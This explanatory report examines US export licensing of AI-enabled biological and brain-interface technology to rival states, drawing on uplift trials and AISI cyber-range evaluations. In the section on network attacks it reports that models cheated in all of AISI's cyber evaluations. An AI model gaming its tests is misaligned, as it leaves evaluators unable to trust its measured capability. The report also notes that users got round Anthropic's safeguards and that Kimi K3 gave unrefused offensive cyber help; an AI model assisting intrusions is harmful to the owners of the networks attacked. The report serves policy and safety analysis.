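# Transferring and licensing dangerous AI-enabled medical and control technology between rival states

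## What changes hands and how an export licence works

An export licence is a government's permission to send a restricted item, or knowledge of it, to a given recipient for a given use. Governments require licences for arms and for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. Some AI systems are now dual-use goods. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

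Medical technology with potential military uses is hard to license. One example is the brain-computer interface, a device that links brain activity to an external machine. In March 2026 China approved an implant from the Shanghai company Neuracle, the first of its type on sale anywhere, according to Hindustan Times' *China wants to get inside your head*. It is for adults partly paralysed by a spinal cord injury. The company tested it on 36 patients and says it helped them hold objects, according to The Insider's *China Became the First Country to Approve a Brain Implant for Commercial Use*. BIS's notice on these interfaces, *Request for Comments Concerning the Imposition of Export Controls...* (2021), mentioned restoring lost function to people disabled by a stroke or spinal cord injury alongside potential military uses, such as better group decisions by soldiers and advanced crewed and uncrewed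 operations. A Chinese military laboratory, the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, has already acquired neural recording systems from the Texas company Plexon, according to Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Export Control Risks For Medical And Research Technology*.

China and the United States are rivals, which here means states that trade with each other and also prepare for conflict. Licensing decisions are harder for a rival than for an enemy under embargo, because applications to export to the enemy are nearly always refused. In 2026 the United States loosened one restriction on China and proposed another. In January the government stopped presuming it would refuse licences for some advanced chips and began to judge applications case by case, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). In October the Treasury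 proposed to prohibit most new private American investment in Chinese brain-interface companies, according to Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface companies* (2026).

This trade involves two kinds of AI capability. Medical capability is what an AI system can do in biology, drug design, diagnosis or neurotechnology, including uses that could cause harm. Examples include software that turns a patient's brain signals into hand movements and software that designs working genetic elements for an automated synthesiser to build. Control capability is what an AI system can do to direct people, machines or networks. A model that can break into computer networks has it, as does a recommendation algorithm that chooses what millions of people watch. Brain interfaces have both capabilities, because the signal that closes a paralysed hand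 can also steer a machine.

Medical and control capability raise the same licensing problem because the same function serves both good and bad uses, so an official cannot approve one use and remove the other. BIS encountered this problem with intrusion software, meaning programs that get past a computer's defences to extract data or change how it runs. When the agency proposed to control it in 2015, it received more than 300 comments, most of them hostile, because the wording also covered common software and tools that defenders use. As Ward, Townsend and Lo recount in *BIS Considers Export Controls on Neurotechnology...* (2021), BIS issued a narrower rule six years later, with an exception for legitimate security work. The agency's controls on genetic synthesis were initially too narrow. They covered the machines but not the software that designs what the machines build, which BIS added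 in October 2021.

### What the recipient can do afterwards

"Transferring a system" can mean at least six different things, which differ in what the recipient can do afterwards. A hospital that buys a finished product, such as an implant, can treat patients with it but depends on the maker for more. A laboratory that buys equipment, such as a synthesiser or a neural recorder, can run its own experiments for as long as the machine works. A recipient of data, such as patient records, genetic sequences or brain recordings, can copy the files and train its own models.

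Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever has a copy can run and alter the model without asking anyone. With API access, the recipient uses the model over a network while the provider keeps the weights, so the provider can monitor the use and cut it off. The recipient may still copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which is the training of another model on its outputs. Know-how is the hardest to take back, because engineers who have learnt a process can repeat and improve it without the supplier. For data and API access, the provider can also take a middle course called managed access, giving a tool or dataset only to vetted users and checking more strictly for riskier items.

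US law fits the older objects on this list better than the newer ones. In 2014 BIS advised that letting someone use software in the cloud without downloading it is not an export of that software. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), stresses that such opinions are specific to their facts. The opinions also predate models whose answers can amount to technical instruction. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS license remote access. The bill had apparently not become law by late June, when the advocacy group FDD Action was still promoting it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

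The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a licence requirement for certain model weights. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and has not enforced it since, but Miller & Chevalier note that the text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026.

### The licence, step by step

Under BIS's *Part 732*, the chapter of the EAR that guides exporters, an exporter's obligations depend on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. An American company that wants to sell its genetic-design software to a university in China, for example, would have to consider what the university will do with the software and what else the university does.

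The company first checks whether the EAR cover the software. They cover everything in the United States and everything of US origin wherever it is, with some exclusions, such as arms, which the State Department regulates. BIS's *Part 734*, the chapter on scope, makes clear that an item does not need a licence just because the EAR cover it.

The next step is to classify the software. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). This software's code is 2D352, where the D stands for software, and the synthesiser it works with is 2B352. The company can ask BIS for a ruling or classify the product itself, in which case it is responsible for any mistakes. Items that are covered by the EAR but not listed are classed as EAR99.

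Before BIS adds an emerging technology to the list, the law requires it to consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether a control would limit its spread. Both factors bear on foreign availability, meaning whether the recipient can get an equivalent elsewhere or build it. A related measure for AI systems is uplift, or how much a system raises a user's chance of completing a task compared with the tools already available.

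Once the company has the item's ECCN, it looks up the destination in the Country Chart, a table with a row for each country and a column for each reason for control. Each ECCN lists one or more of these reasons. An X in the cell for that country and reason means that the export needs a licence. For 2D352 the reason is chemical and biological weapons, and Ward and colleagues list China and Russia among the countries with an X.

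An export can need a licence because of who will finally use the item (the end user) or what they will use it for (the end use), even where the chart requires none. The main instrument is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that BIS often refuses. If the university is on it, even an ordinary EAR99 item may need a licence. BIS can also use what exporters call an is-informed letter to tell a single company that it needs a licence for named exports, without making a general rule.

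The reach of the Entity List depends partly on diplomacy. In September 2025 BIS expanded it to cover foreign companies at least half owned by listed organisations. The aim was to stop diversion, which is the movement of an item from its approved user or use to another. Less than two months later, during trade talks with China, BIS suspended the expansion until November 2026.

BIS lets an exporter rely on what the customer says unless there are "red flags", such as an order that does not fit the buyer's needs or a buyer who turns down the usual installation and testing. If there is a red flag, the exporter must inquire, and it may not avoid that duty by telling its sales staff to stop asking questions. This is probably a weak filter for a general-purpose AI tool, since almost any order fits almost any buyer's needs.

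If a licence is required, the company checks the licence exceptions, which are conditional standing permissions. The exception for intrusion software covers most destinations but excludes government users in certain countries, including Russia. Exceptions mostly lift requirements that come from the list and the chart. An exporter cannot use them if its customer is under an order denying it export privileges, or if the exporter knows that a violation is about to occur.

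If no licence exception covers the export, the company applies for a licence. BIS's *Part 750* gives the agency 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application and have 30 days to object with reasons. A department that doesn't respond in that time is treated as consenting. Applications for biological items such as 2D352 also involve the Shield, an interagency group chaired by the State Department. Disputes go up through three committees and can reach the President.

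An application can take longer than the 90 days because the clock stops while BIS negotiates changes with the applicant, checks the recipient on site or seeks assurances from the other government about the end use. On-site checks matter a good deal between rivals, because BIS takes it into account if the host government prevents one. Miller & Chevalier also found that BIS processed applications more slowly on average in 2025 and early 2026 than before.

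If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must tell the applicant what changes, if any, would make it reconsider, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. According to the National Law Review, a licence typically limits approval to specific items, users, intermediaries, destinations and quantities for a set period, and adds conditions such as reports or end-use statements. A false statement in the application voids the licence from the day of issue, and BIS may revoke any licence without notice.

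### Movement after the first sale, and movement without a shipment

An item stays under American jurisdiction after it is exported. If a German hospital buys the software and sends it on to China, that is a reexport, and it needs a licence if a direct export to China would have needed one, unless an exception applies. A change of user or use inside China counts as an in-country transfer and can also need a licence.

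The EAR also apply to some goods that have never been in the United States. A product can be covered because of its controlled American content, for which the threshold is 25 per cent of the product's value for most destinations and lower, or zero, for some items and countries. It can also be covered because of the technology and tools used to make it. For example, two German subsidiaries of Bosch made sensors and automotive software in plants that relied on equipment derived from US technology, and the end users included Huawei or its affiliates. BIS held that these products needed American licences, and in June 2026 it fined Bosch about $36 million.

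A deemed export is the release of restricted technology or source code to a foreign national inside the exporting country, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. A conversation or a look at a screen can be enough. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) limit the rule to technology and source code, excluding object code, the form of a program that machines run. BIS's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States, so a laboratory may need a licence for one engineer but not for another born in the same country.

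Published information generally falls outside the EAR. BIS treats unclassified technology or software as published once the public can get it and is free to pass it on, for example from a library or an open website. Results of fundamental research are also exempt if the researchers are free to publish them and intend to, but they become subject to the EAR again if the institution decides to keep them proprietary. Exceptions include some encryption software and files for making firearms, which can remain controlled even when published. Americans also may not support a weapons programme, even with public material.

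This exemption is awkward for AI because it depends on whether information is public, regardless of how dangerous it is. On a plain reading, model weights that a developer posts for anyone to download fall outside the EAR, while equally capable weights that a competitor keeps private remain subject to it.

### The other kind of licence

Companies also use the word "licence" for a private contract in which the owner of a patent, copyright or trade secret permits someone else to use it, usually for money. A transfer may need both this commercial licence from the owner and an export licence from the state, because neither replaces the other.

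An American company might want a Chinese manufacturer to build its brain implant. The manufacturer needs the patent owner's permission to use the invention wherever a patent protects it. It can read the published patent without an export licence, because that text is outside the EAR. But a patent seldom contains everything a factory needs. The unpublished drawings, source code and process notes remain subject to the EAR, and the company must obtain an export licence before sharing them if their classification, destination or recipient requires one. The patent permission and the export licence can end at different times. If BIS revokes the export licence partway through the work, the contract may remain in force even though the parties can no longer lawfully carry it out, so there is good reason to provide for revocation in the contract.

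A transfer may also need a third permission, from the other state's government. BIS states that complying with the EAR does not exempt anyone from foreign law, and China licenses exports of its own technology. A joint project in which each partner contributes software can therefore need an export licence from each government and a commercial licence from each owner.

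## Measuring the danger and what withholding achieves

An officer deciding whether a rival may have a dangerous AI system must estimate how much harm the system would add, which depends on its uplift, and how long a refusal would keep the rival from getting an equivalent, which depends on foreign availability. Refusing is hardly worth a diplomatic quarrel if the rival will have an equivalent next month anyway, or if the system is harmless, even if the rival could never build it.

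Researchers have measured both the danger and what withholding achieves, but seldom for the kind of case a licensing officer faces. Most uplift studies test amateurs, or software working alone, while the applicant's customer is more likely to be a university, a company or a state laboratory. Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones mostly cover general ability or cyber-attacks.

### Uplift in biology

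The best experiment on biological uplift is a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's 153 participants, who had little or no laboratory experience and were mostly undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use the internet and large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), and the other 76 could use only the internet. The participants worked without human guidance in a real laboratory for eight weeks, on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The language models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

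The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance, but the trial could also have missed a real effect because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with language models and 19 per cent without. They calculated that, at the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

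After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to a language model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 per cent credible interval, the range that holds 95 per cent of the probability under their model, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Access may therefore have cut the chance of success by about a quarter, or it may have more than doubled it, although some benefit is more likely than none. Novices with access also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish.

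The models may have helped so little partly because laboratory work takes manual skill that is hard to learn from text, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful source. Better models would do little to fix a lack of manual skill. But the models also often gave wrong advice, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the participants' transcripts for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial therefore probably understates what current models would do for the same novices, but measuring the difference would take a new trial.

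The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a much larger effect on a different measure, whether non-experts could write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Those with AI were almost five times as likely to do so as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The two results can both be right, because writing a protocol comes before carrying it out, and the novices in the trial also did better on the early steps than on the last ones.

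Models do better still when the whole test takes place on a computer. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, models matched or beat biologists with doctorates on well-documented technical procedures but had mixed results on tasks that needed creativity. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) cautions, however, that a biological design from an AI model may not work, and that someone has to make and test it to find out.

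None of this measures what a rival state would gain. Hong and colleagues gave novices equipment and materials, but a state laboratory also has trained staff. Trained biologists may get more out of the same model than novices do, because they can spot wrong answers and ask better follow-up questions, or they may get less, because they already know much of the information it provides. Hong and colleagues advise against using their result to estimate the worst-case risk from the most advanced models.

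Assessments by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, are closer to the officer's case because they cover well-resourced groups. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with making existing chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making new ones. In the system card (a model's safety report) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced people who meant harm. In July it again found CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities in Claude Opus 5.

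The CB-2 threshold is high. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic used to describe it in terms of help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the current wording, a model crosses the threshold if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Under either wording, a model can add considerable danger without reaching CB-2, so a negative finding should reassure a licensing officer only a little. The remark about well-resourced users matters more, because a rival state is among the best-resourced users.

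These are also a company's judgements of its own product, and outsiders can't easily repeat them. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examined the public evidence for Anthropic's finding that a later model, Mythos 5.1, did not reach CB-2 either, and pointed out how much the finding depends on tests that need a lot of human labour.

### Attacks on computer networks

Control capability is easier to measure when it is hacking, because the attack happens inside a computer, where an evaluator can see whether it worked. Biological harm also requires materials, equipment and physical work. For that reason, SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* expects biological danger to appear as a gradual rise in uplift, with no single clear threshold.

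AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines, and an attacker must complete 32 steps. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April 2026. In May AISI reported that a newer version of the model had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI also gives models separate expert-level tasks that each test one skill. No model could do any of these before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

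Those ranges had weak defences. The newest result comes from a harder one, which AISI built with stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models carried out original security research that the institute had not seen from earlier ones.

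The test conditions are a reason to read the result more cautiously. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models skip a stage of the attack. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, an official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The security company Irregular had tested GPT-6 Astra in September. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Together, the two evaluations suggest that the best models can break into a fairly well-protected network with no human defenders.

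The main difficulty in applying AISI's results to a licence for a rival state is that AISI measured what the models can do alone, not how much they would help a human attacker. A state with a professional hacking service can probably break into a network like this already, so the models would mostly help it attempt more attacks. At $168 a run, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000.

Scores also depend on how the evaluator runs the test. AISI has found that a model's measured capability changes when it is allowed more computing power, and that models cheated in all of the institute's cyber evaluations. An officer comparing an American model with a Chinese one therefore needs to know how much computing power each model was allowed and whether anyone checked for cheating.

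### How long a refusal lasts

For a physical instrument, an officer can look for a competing product on the market, such as a Chinese-made cytometer (a machine that counts and sorts cells). For an AI model, analysts usually measure the rival's lag by taking its best model and finding how much earlier the supplier's own models first performed as well.

AISI did this in July 2026 for leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, performed about as well as American models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It considers the 7-month figure weaker evidence because it has far fewer cyber ranges than short tasks. Because the lag differs by type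 of task, a buyer who wants help with short, separate tasks will find a substitute sooner than one who wants a system that can run a long attack unaided.

AISI tested only cyber capability and warned that readers cannot infer anything about other fields, so an officer considering genetic-design software can't rely on the seven-month estimate. The estimate is also based on past models. GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI doesn't claim to know whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

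Later evidence suggests that they may take longer. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, written in late 2026, still put a Chinese equivalent of Mythos some months away. If that is right, China's lag behind Mythos will exceed seven months.

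Estimates of general ability fall in a similar range. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the gap between Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. 80,000 Hours puts it at six and a half months. Both estimates may rest on the same data, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. The Tom's Hardware article adds that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States restricts Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad and American developers guard against distillation.

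Chinese state media report a much smaller gap. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. A percentage can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising, and the figure varies a lot with the choice of test. On the index that Tom's Hardware used in late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best public American model scored 65.

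How long a refusal lasts also depends on what else reaches the rival. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if China could not follow so closely. Chinese companies distil American models, reuse methods that American laboratories have proved, read their publications and, in some cases, benefit from smuggled chips or stolen secrets. Refusing a licence closes only one of these channels, and it may not stop some users. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had got round its safeguards, including those meant to keep out users in certain regions. Anthropic described these people as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm.

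With specialised biological tools, a rival might instead rebuild the tool from its published description. Some developers withhold part of a tool's method or data to prevent this. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AI coding agents could help people build or modify such tools themselves. AISI has built a test for this kind of rebuilding with SecureBio and describes it in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). As agents get better at rebuilding tools, an officer gains less time by refusing to license the original.

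### A worked example

A simple inequality combines the two estimates. Withholding pays if

m(h − b) > c

where m is the number of months until the rival has a substitute, h is the harm that withholding averts each month, b is the benefit lost each month (patients who go untreated, for example, or sales that go to someone else), and c is the one-off diplomatic cost of refusing.

The following numbers are invented, in arbitrary units. Let h = 10, b = 4 and c = 30. Each month of delay is worth 10 − 4 = 6. With a lag of four months, withholding gains 24 but loses 30, so the officer should grant the licence. With a lag of seven months, it gains 42, so the officer should refuse. The break-even point is c/(h − b), or five months. AISI's range of 4 to 7 months includes that point, so an officer with these numbers and the best public estimate for cyber still could not decide. If h is smaller than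 b, no lag is long enough to justify refusal.

In practice h is harder to estimate than m, and the novice trial gives a sense of how much harder. Its central estimate was 1.42, with a credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If we assume, purely for illustration, that harm rises in proportion to the extra success a model gives its users, and that 1.42 corresponds to h = 10, the ends of the interval correspond to an h of about −6 and about 39. Withholding is never worthwhile at the low end, but becomes worthwhile within a month at the high end. An officer this unsure about the harm would gain little from a more precise estimate of the lag.

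### What the formula leaves out

An estimate of average monthly harm can miss a small chance of catastrophe. Biological agents can spread by themselves, so one release could do more damage than years of ordinary misuse. In principle, the officer can add this risk to h. Suppose the system creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of a disaster that does 10,000 units of harm (again an invented figure). That adds 10 to h, and even a four-month delay is worth 64, well above the cost of 30. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it adds only 1, the delay is worth 28, and refusal is not justified. Neither a trial with 153 participants nor a cyber range can distinguish between those two probabilities, so the decision rests on the officer's judgement about an event that nobody has observed.

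Refusing to sell may also change m, which the formula treats as fixed, because a rival that cannot buy the technology has a stronger reason to develop its own. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, is trying to replace American chips with Huawei's, according to Tom's Hardware. In the invented example, if a refusal prompts a programme that produces a substitute in four months instead of seven, the gain falls from 42 to 24 and the refusal is no longer worthwhile. The supplier also loses whatever influence it had over a customer that no longer needs it. But a rival may intend to build its own system anyway, and selling to it can speed that up by giving it something to learn from.

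The effect of withholding also depends on the kind of substitute the rival adopts. The formula counts nothing after month m, which assumes that the rival is then in the same position as if it had received a licence. But a licensed system may come with monitoring and safeguards, whereas users of an open-weight substitute can remove or avoid both because they hold the weights. Kimi K3 helped the British and American testers with offensive cyber operations without refusing. If denying a licence pushes users towards models like that, some of the harm averted in the early months will occur later.

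The value of a month of delay also varies. AISI values the lag because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to fix weaknesses before similar capabilities spread. Delay only postpones the harm unless defenders use that time. If they do, the harm is smaller even after the rival catches up, and the formula undercounts the value of withholding.

Finally, the formula assumes that the government would consider some lag long enough. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be before it could slow its own AI development. No one had a clear answer. She inferred from American policies that the United States treats a larger lead as always better, and she attributes this more to the threat Americans perceive than to any measured gap. An official who thinks this way will tend to refuse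 licences even when the rival is a few weeks from a substitute, and will give little weight to b and c.

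## Controlling the product or the recipient: laboratory instruments and brain interfaces

A government can require a licence to export a particular product or to supply a particular recipient. Controlling a product affects almost every buyer in the countries concerned, including hospitals, while controlling a recipient affects almost everything it might order. BIS has controlled some laboratory instruments by describing the product. It tried to do the same for brain interfaces but has not finished, and in the meantime it has relied on naming a Chinese military laboratory.

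### Instruments that feed biological design

In January 2025 BIS created a new entry on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 3A069, for two kinds of laboratory instrument. One is the high-parameter flow cytometer. Researchers attach fluorescent dyes to the molecules they want to find in or on cells, then send the cells one at a time through a laser beam, and detectors measure the light each cell gives off. More detectors let researchers tell more dyes apart and measure more features of the same cell. A spectral cytometer records the full range of colours from each cell, which helps to separate dyes that look alike. The entry also covers cell sorters, which divide cells into groups based on these measurements.

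The other instrument is a type of mass spectrometer built for top-down proteomics. Proteomics is the study of the proteins an organism makes. The machine passes a liquid mixture of molecules through a column to separate them, then weighs them. Many laboratories cut proteins into fragments before weighing them, but top-down methods keep each protein whole, which preserves information about how the cell has modified it.

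BIS restricted these instruments because it considered them "highly suitable for generating large, detailed biological datasets", according to WilmerHale's *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment*. An AI model can search such datasets for patterns in how molecules and cells work, and a biological design tool can use those patterns to propose new molecules. The Commerce Department said it feared uses in human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, synthetic materials and "possibly biological weapons", OODA Loop's *U.S. imposing new export controls on biotech equipment over China concerns* reported. BIS also cited evidence that certain countries were trying to gain a military advantage from these technologies.

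A rival with a cytometer still needs a trained model, a design that works and a laboratory to make the weapon. It may not even need the cytometer, because it can train the model on measurements that other laboratories have published. BIS's argument is strongest for data that nobody publishes, such as measurements of the rival's own soldiers or of an agent it is developing in secret.

### Who needs a licence for 3A069

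The instruments used to come under ECCN 3A999, which carries lighter requirements. Under the new code, an exporter needs a licence for every destination outside Country Group A:1, a group of close American allies. However, the law firm Baker McKenzie notes that a licence exception covers shipments of the instruments to the many countries in Country Group B, apart from Iraq and Pakistan. China is not in Group B, and BIS presumes that it will refuse applications for China. It applies the same policy to the technology for developing and making the instruments, which has its own code, 3E069.

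The rule excludes certain medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised for sale or exempted from advance notification. A Chinese hospital can therefore buy an authorised cytometer without a licence under 3A069 and use it to examine a leukaemia patient's blood. If the same hospital wants a research model to find out why the patient's treatment failed, the exclusion does not help, because it depends on the FDA's decision about the instrument, regardless of who is buying it or why. A manufacturer may have little reason to seek FDA authorisation for an instrument that it sells mainly to researchers.

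### The threshold of 26 detectors

A cytometer falls under 3A069 if it has 26 or more detectors or channels, or if it is "specially designed" for spectral analysis. The US-China Business Council, which represents more than 270 American companies that do business in China, objected that Chinese buyers could already get such instruments at home. According to its *USCBC Comment on Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology*, two Chinese companies had published details of spectral products, one with 64 channels and the other with 38.

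The Council's members lose money when BIS refuses licences, and its comment did not name the two companies or give any sales or test results. An instrument with many channels is not necessarily sensitive or reliable. If the Chinese products were as good as the American ones and no more expensive, American companies would presumably have had few Chinese sales left to lose. But BIS chose to measure danger by the number of detectors, and on that measure the second Chinese product exceeded the limit by almost half and the first by much more. In the formula for withholding, the number of months until the rival has a substitute is close to zero for a laboratory that needs only the channels, but longer for one that needs whatever else the American instrument does better.

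Raising the threshold would not fully solve this. A limit above 64 detectors would address the objection about foreign availability but might leave few instruments for the rule to cover. BIS would also have to rewrite the clause on spectral analysis, which applies regardless of the number of detectors. Any numerical limit also encourages manufacturers to design instruments that stay just under it. A conventional cytometer with 25 detectors is outside 3A069 but can measure nearly as much as one the rule covers. Thresholds for model weights have the same weakness.

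The Council complained that mass spectrometer competitors manufacturing in Singapore, Britain and the European Union would not need licences under the American rule. It also reported that 43 per cent of the companies in its member survey had been affected by US export controls, and that 48 per cent of those, or about a fifth of all the companies surveyed, had lost sales to Chinese competitors. The survey covered export controls in general, so it does not measure how many sales companies lost because of the instrument rule.

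BIS put the rule into force on 16 January 2025, the day it was published, and took comments only afterwards. The Council asked BIS to suspend it for at least 60 days. The rule appears to remain in force unchanged. In mid-2026, *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) was still an interim final rule, which has full legal force while the agency considers comments. The announcements on BIS's *News and Updates* page from July 2025 to July 2026 include changes for chips, firearms and exports to Syria, but none for these instruments.

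### Five years without a brain-interface rule

BIS also began with a product description for brain-computer interfaces. In November 2018 it named them as one of 14 broad categories of technology that might need new export controls, and it received about 13 comments on the interfaces. Several commenters asked for rules that allied countries would adopt together. One warned that research would otherwise move to countries without such rules, and said earlier restrictions had harmed American makers of commercial satellites and of lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

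In October 2021 BIS asked for comments on brain interfaces alone. It defined them as providing "a direct communication pathway between an enhanced or wired brain and an external device", with information flowing in both directions. It said they often turn brain signals into commands, which can control a machine, perhaps pass to another person, or help to assess or enhance the user. BIS had not yet decided what to restrict. It asked 12 questions, including whether the United States led the field, whether foreign companies already sold such devices, whether export controls on software would do more damage than those on hardware, and whether an attacker could alter brain data to influence the user.

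The companies that replied mostly wanted BIS not to restrict medical devices. Synchron, a New York company developing an implant for paralysed people, asked the agency to restrict only non-medical uses, as Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Could Harm Innovation, Use of Brain-Computer Tech, BIS Hears* reported. It argued that the United States had a major lead in implanted interfaces and that export controls would erode it. Blackrock Neurotech asked BIS to exempt devices for rehabilitation, such as advanced prosthetics.

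Medtronic, a large maker of medical devices, accepted that there were legitimate security concerns but described how a rule could affect patients. The rule might stop the company from running clinical trials abroad or working with its foreign affiliates. Medtronic might also need deemed export licences before foreign employees in the United States could see the technology. Any of these restrictions would slow device development for American patients as well as foreign ones.

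Carmakers also objected, because they hoped to use brain signals in crash-avoidance systems for drivers with slow reactions. Their trade association said research was "well underway" in China and the European Union. Alik Widge, a neurotechnology researcher at the University of Minnesota, considered export controls premature because no working interface could yet improve on normal human abilities. His objection is relevant to the military uses BIS had in mind, since an army gains little from a device that only restores what a healthy soldier can already do. The objection is weaker for machines that a soldier could steer by thought, because the advantage might come from the machine.

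BIS held a two-day conference on export controls for brain-computer interfaces in February 2023. The first speaker after the opening remarks was Blair Casey of the Team Gleason Foundation, a patients' group that provides equipment to people with the nerve disease ALS. Casey argued that technology has to serve as the cure until there is one. The slides, published as BIS's *Brain Computer Interface Export Controls Conference* (2023), give average survival after diagnosis as two to five years. A one-year delay in approving a device would therefore take up a large part of many patients' remaining lives.

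In another talk, Tongele Tongele, a BIS official whose slides carried a disclaimer that they were not the agency's official position, said that BIS would not restrict a whole category such as brain interfaces, or even a branch of it. An export control has to cover specific hardware, software or technical information, described by specific parameters and with specific reasons. This makes Synchron's proposal hard to turn into a rule, because "non-medical" describes a use. The obvious technical parameters for an implant, such as the number of electrodes or the speed of decoding, would also catch the better medical devices, because more electrodes and faster decoding give a patient finer control of a hand.

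BIS had issued no rule by August 2026, when the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) described the export controls as proposed but not final. Even "proposed" overstates their progress, since the 2021 notice contained questions but no draft rule. One question was whether foreign companies had brought such devices to market, and the answer changed in March 2026, when China approved Neuracle's implant for sale. If BIS writes a rule now, it will have to identify a capability that American companies have and Neuracle lacks.

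### Naming the laboratory

BIS can restrict a recipient without settling any of these questions. In December 2021, a week after the comment period on brain interfaces closed, it put China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its research institutes on the Entity List. BIS accused them of using "biotechnology processes" to support the Chinese military, including to create "brain-control weaponry", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS adds 37 entities to Entity List for supporting Chinese, Iranian militaries* (2021). BIS would review licence applications for all items subject to the EAR with a presumption of denial, and would allow no licence exceptions.

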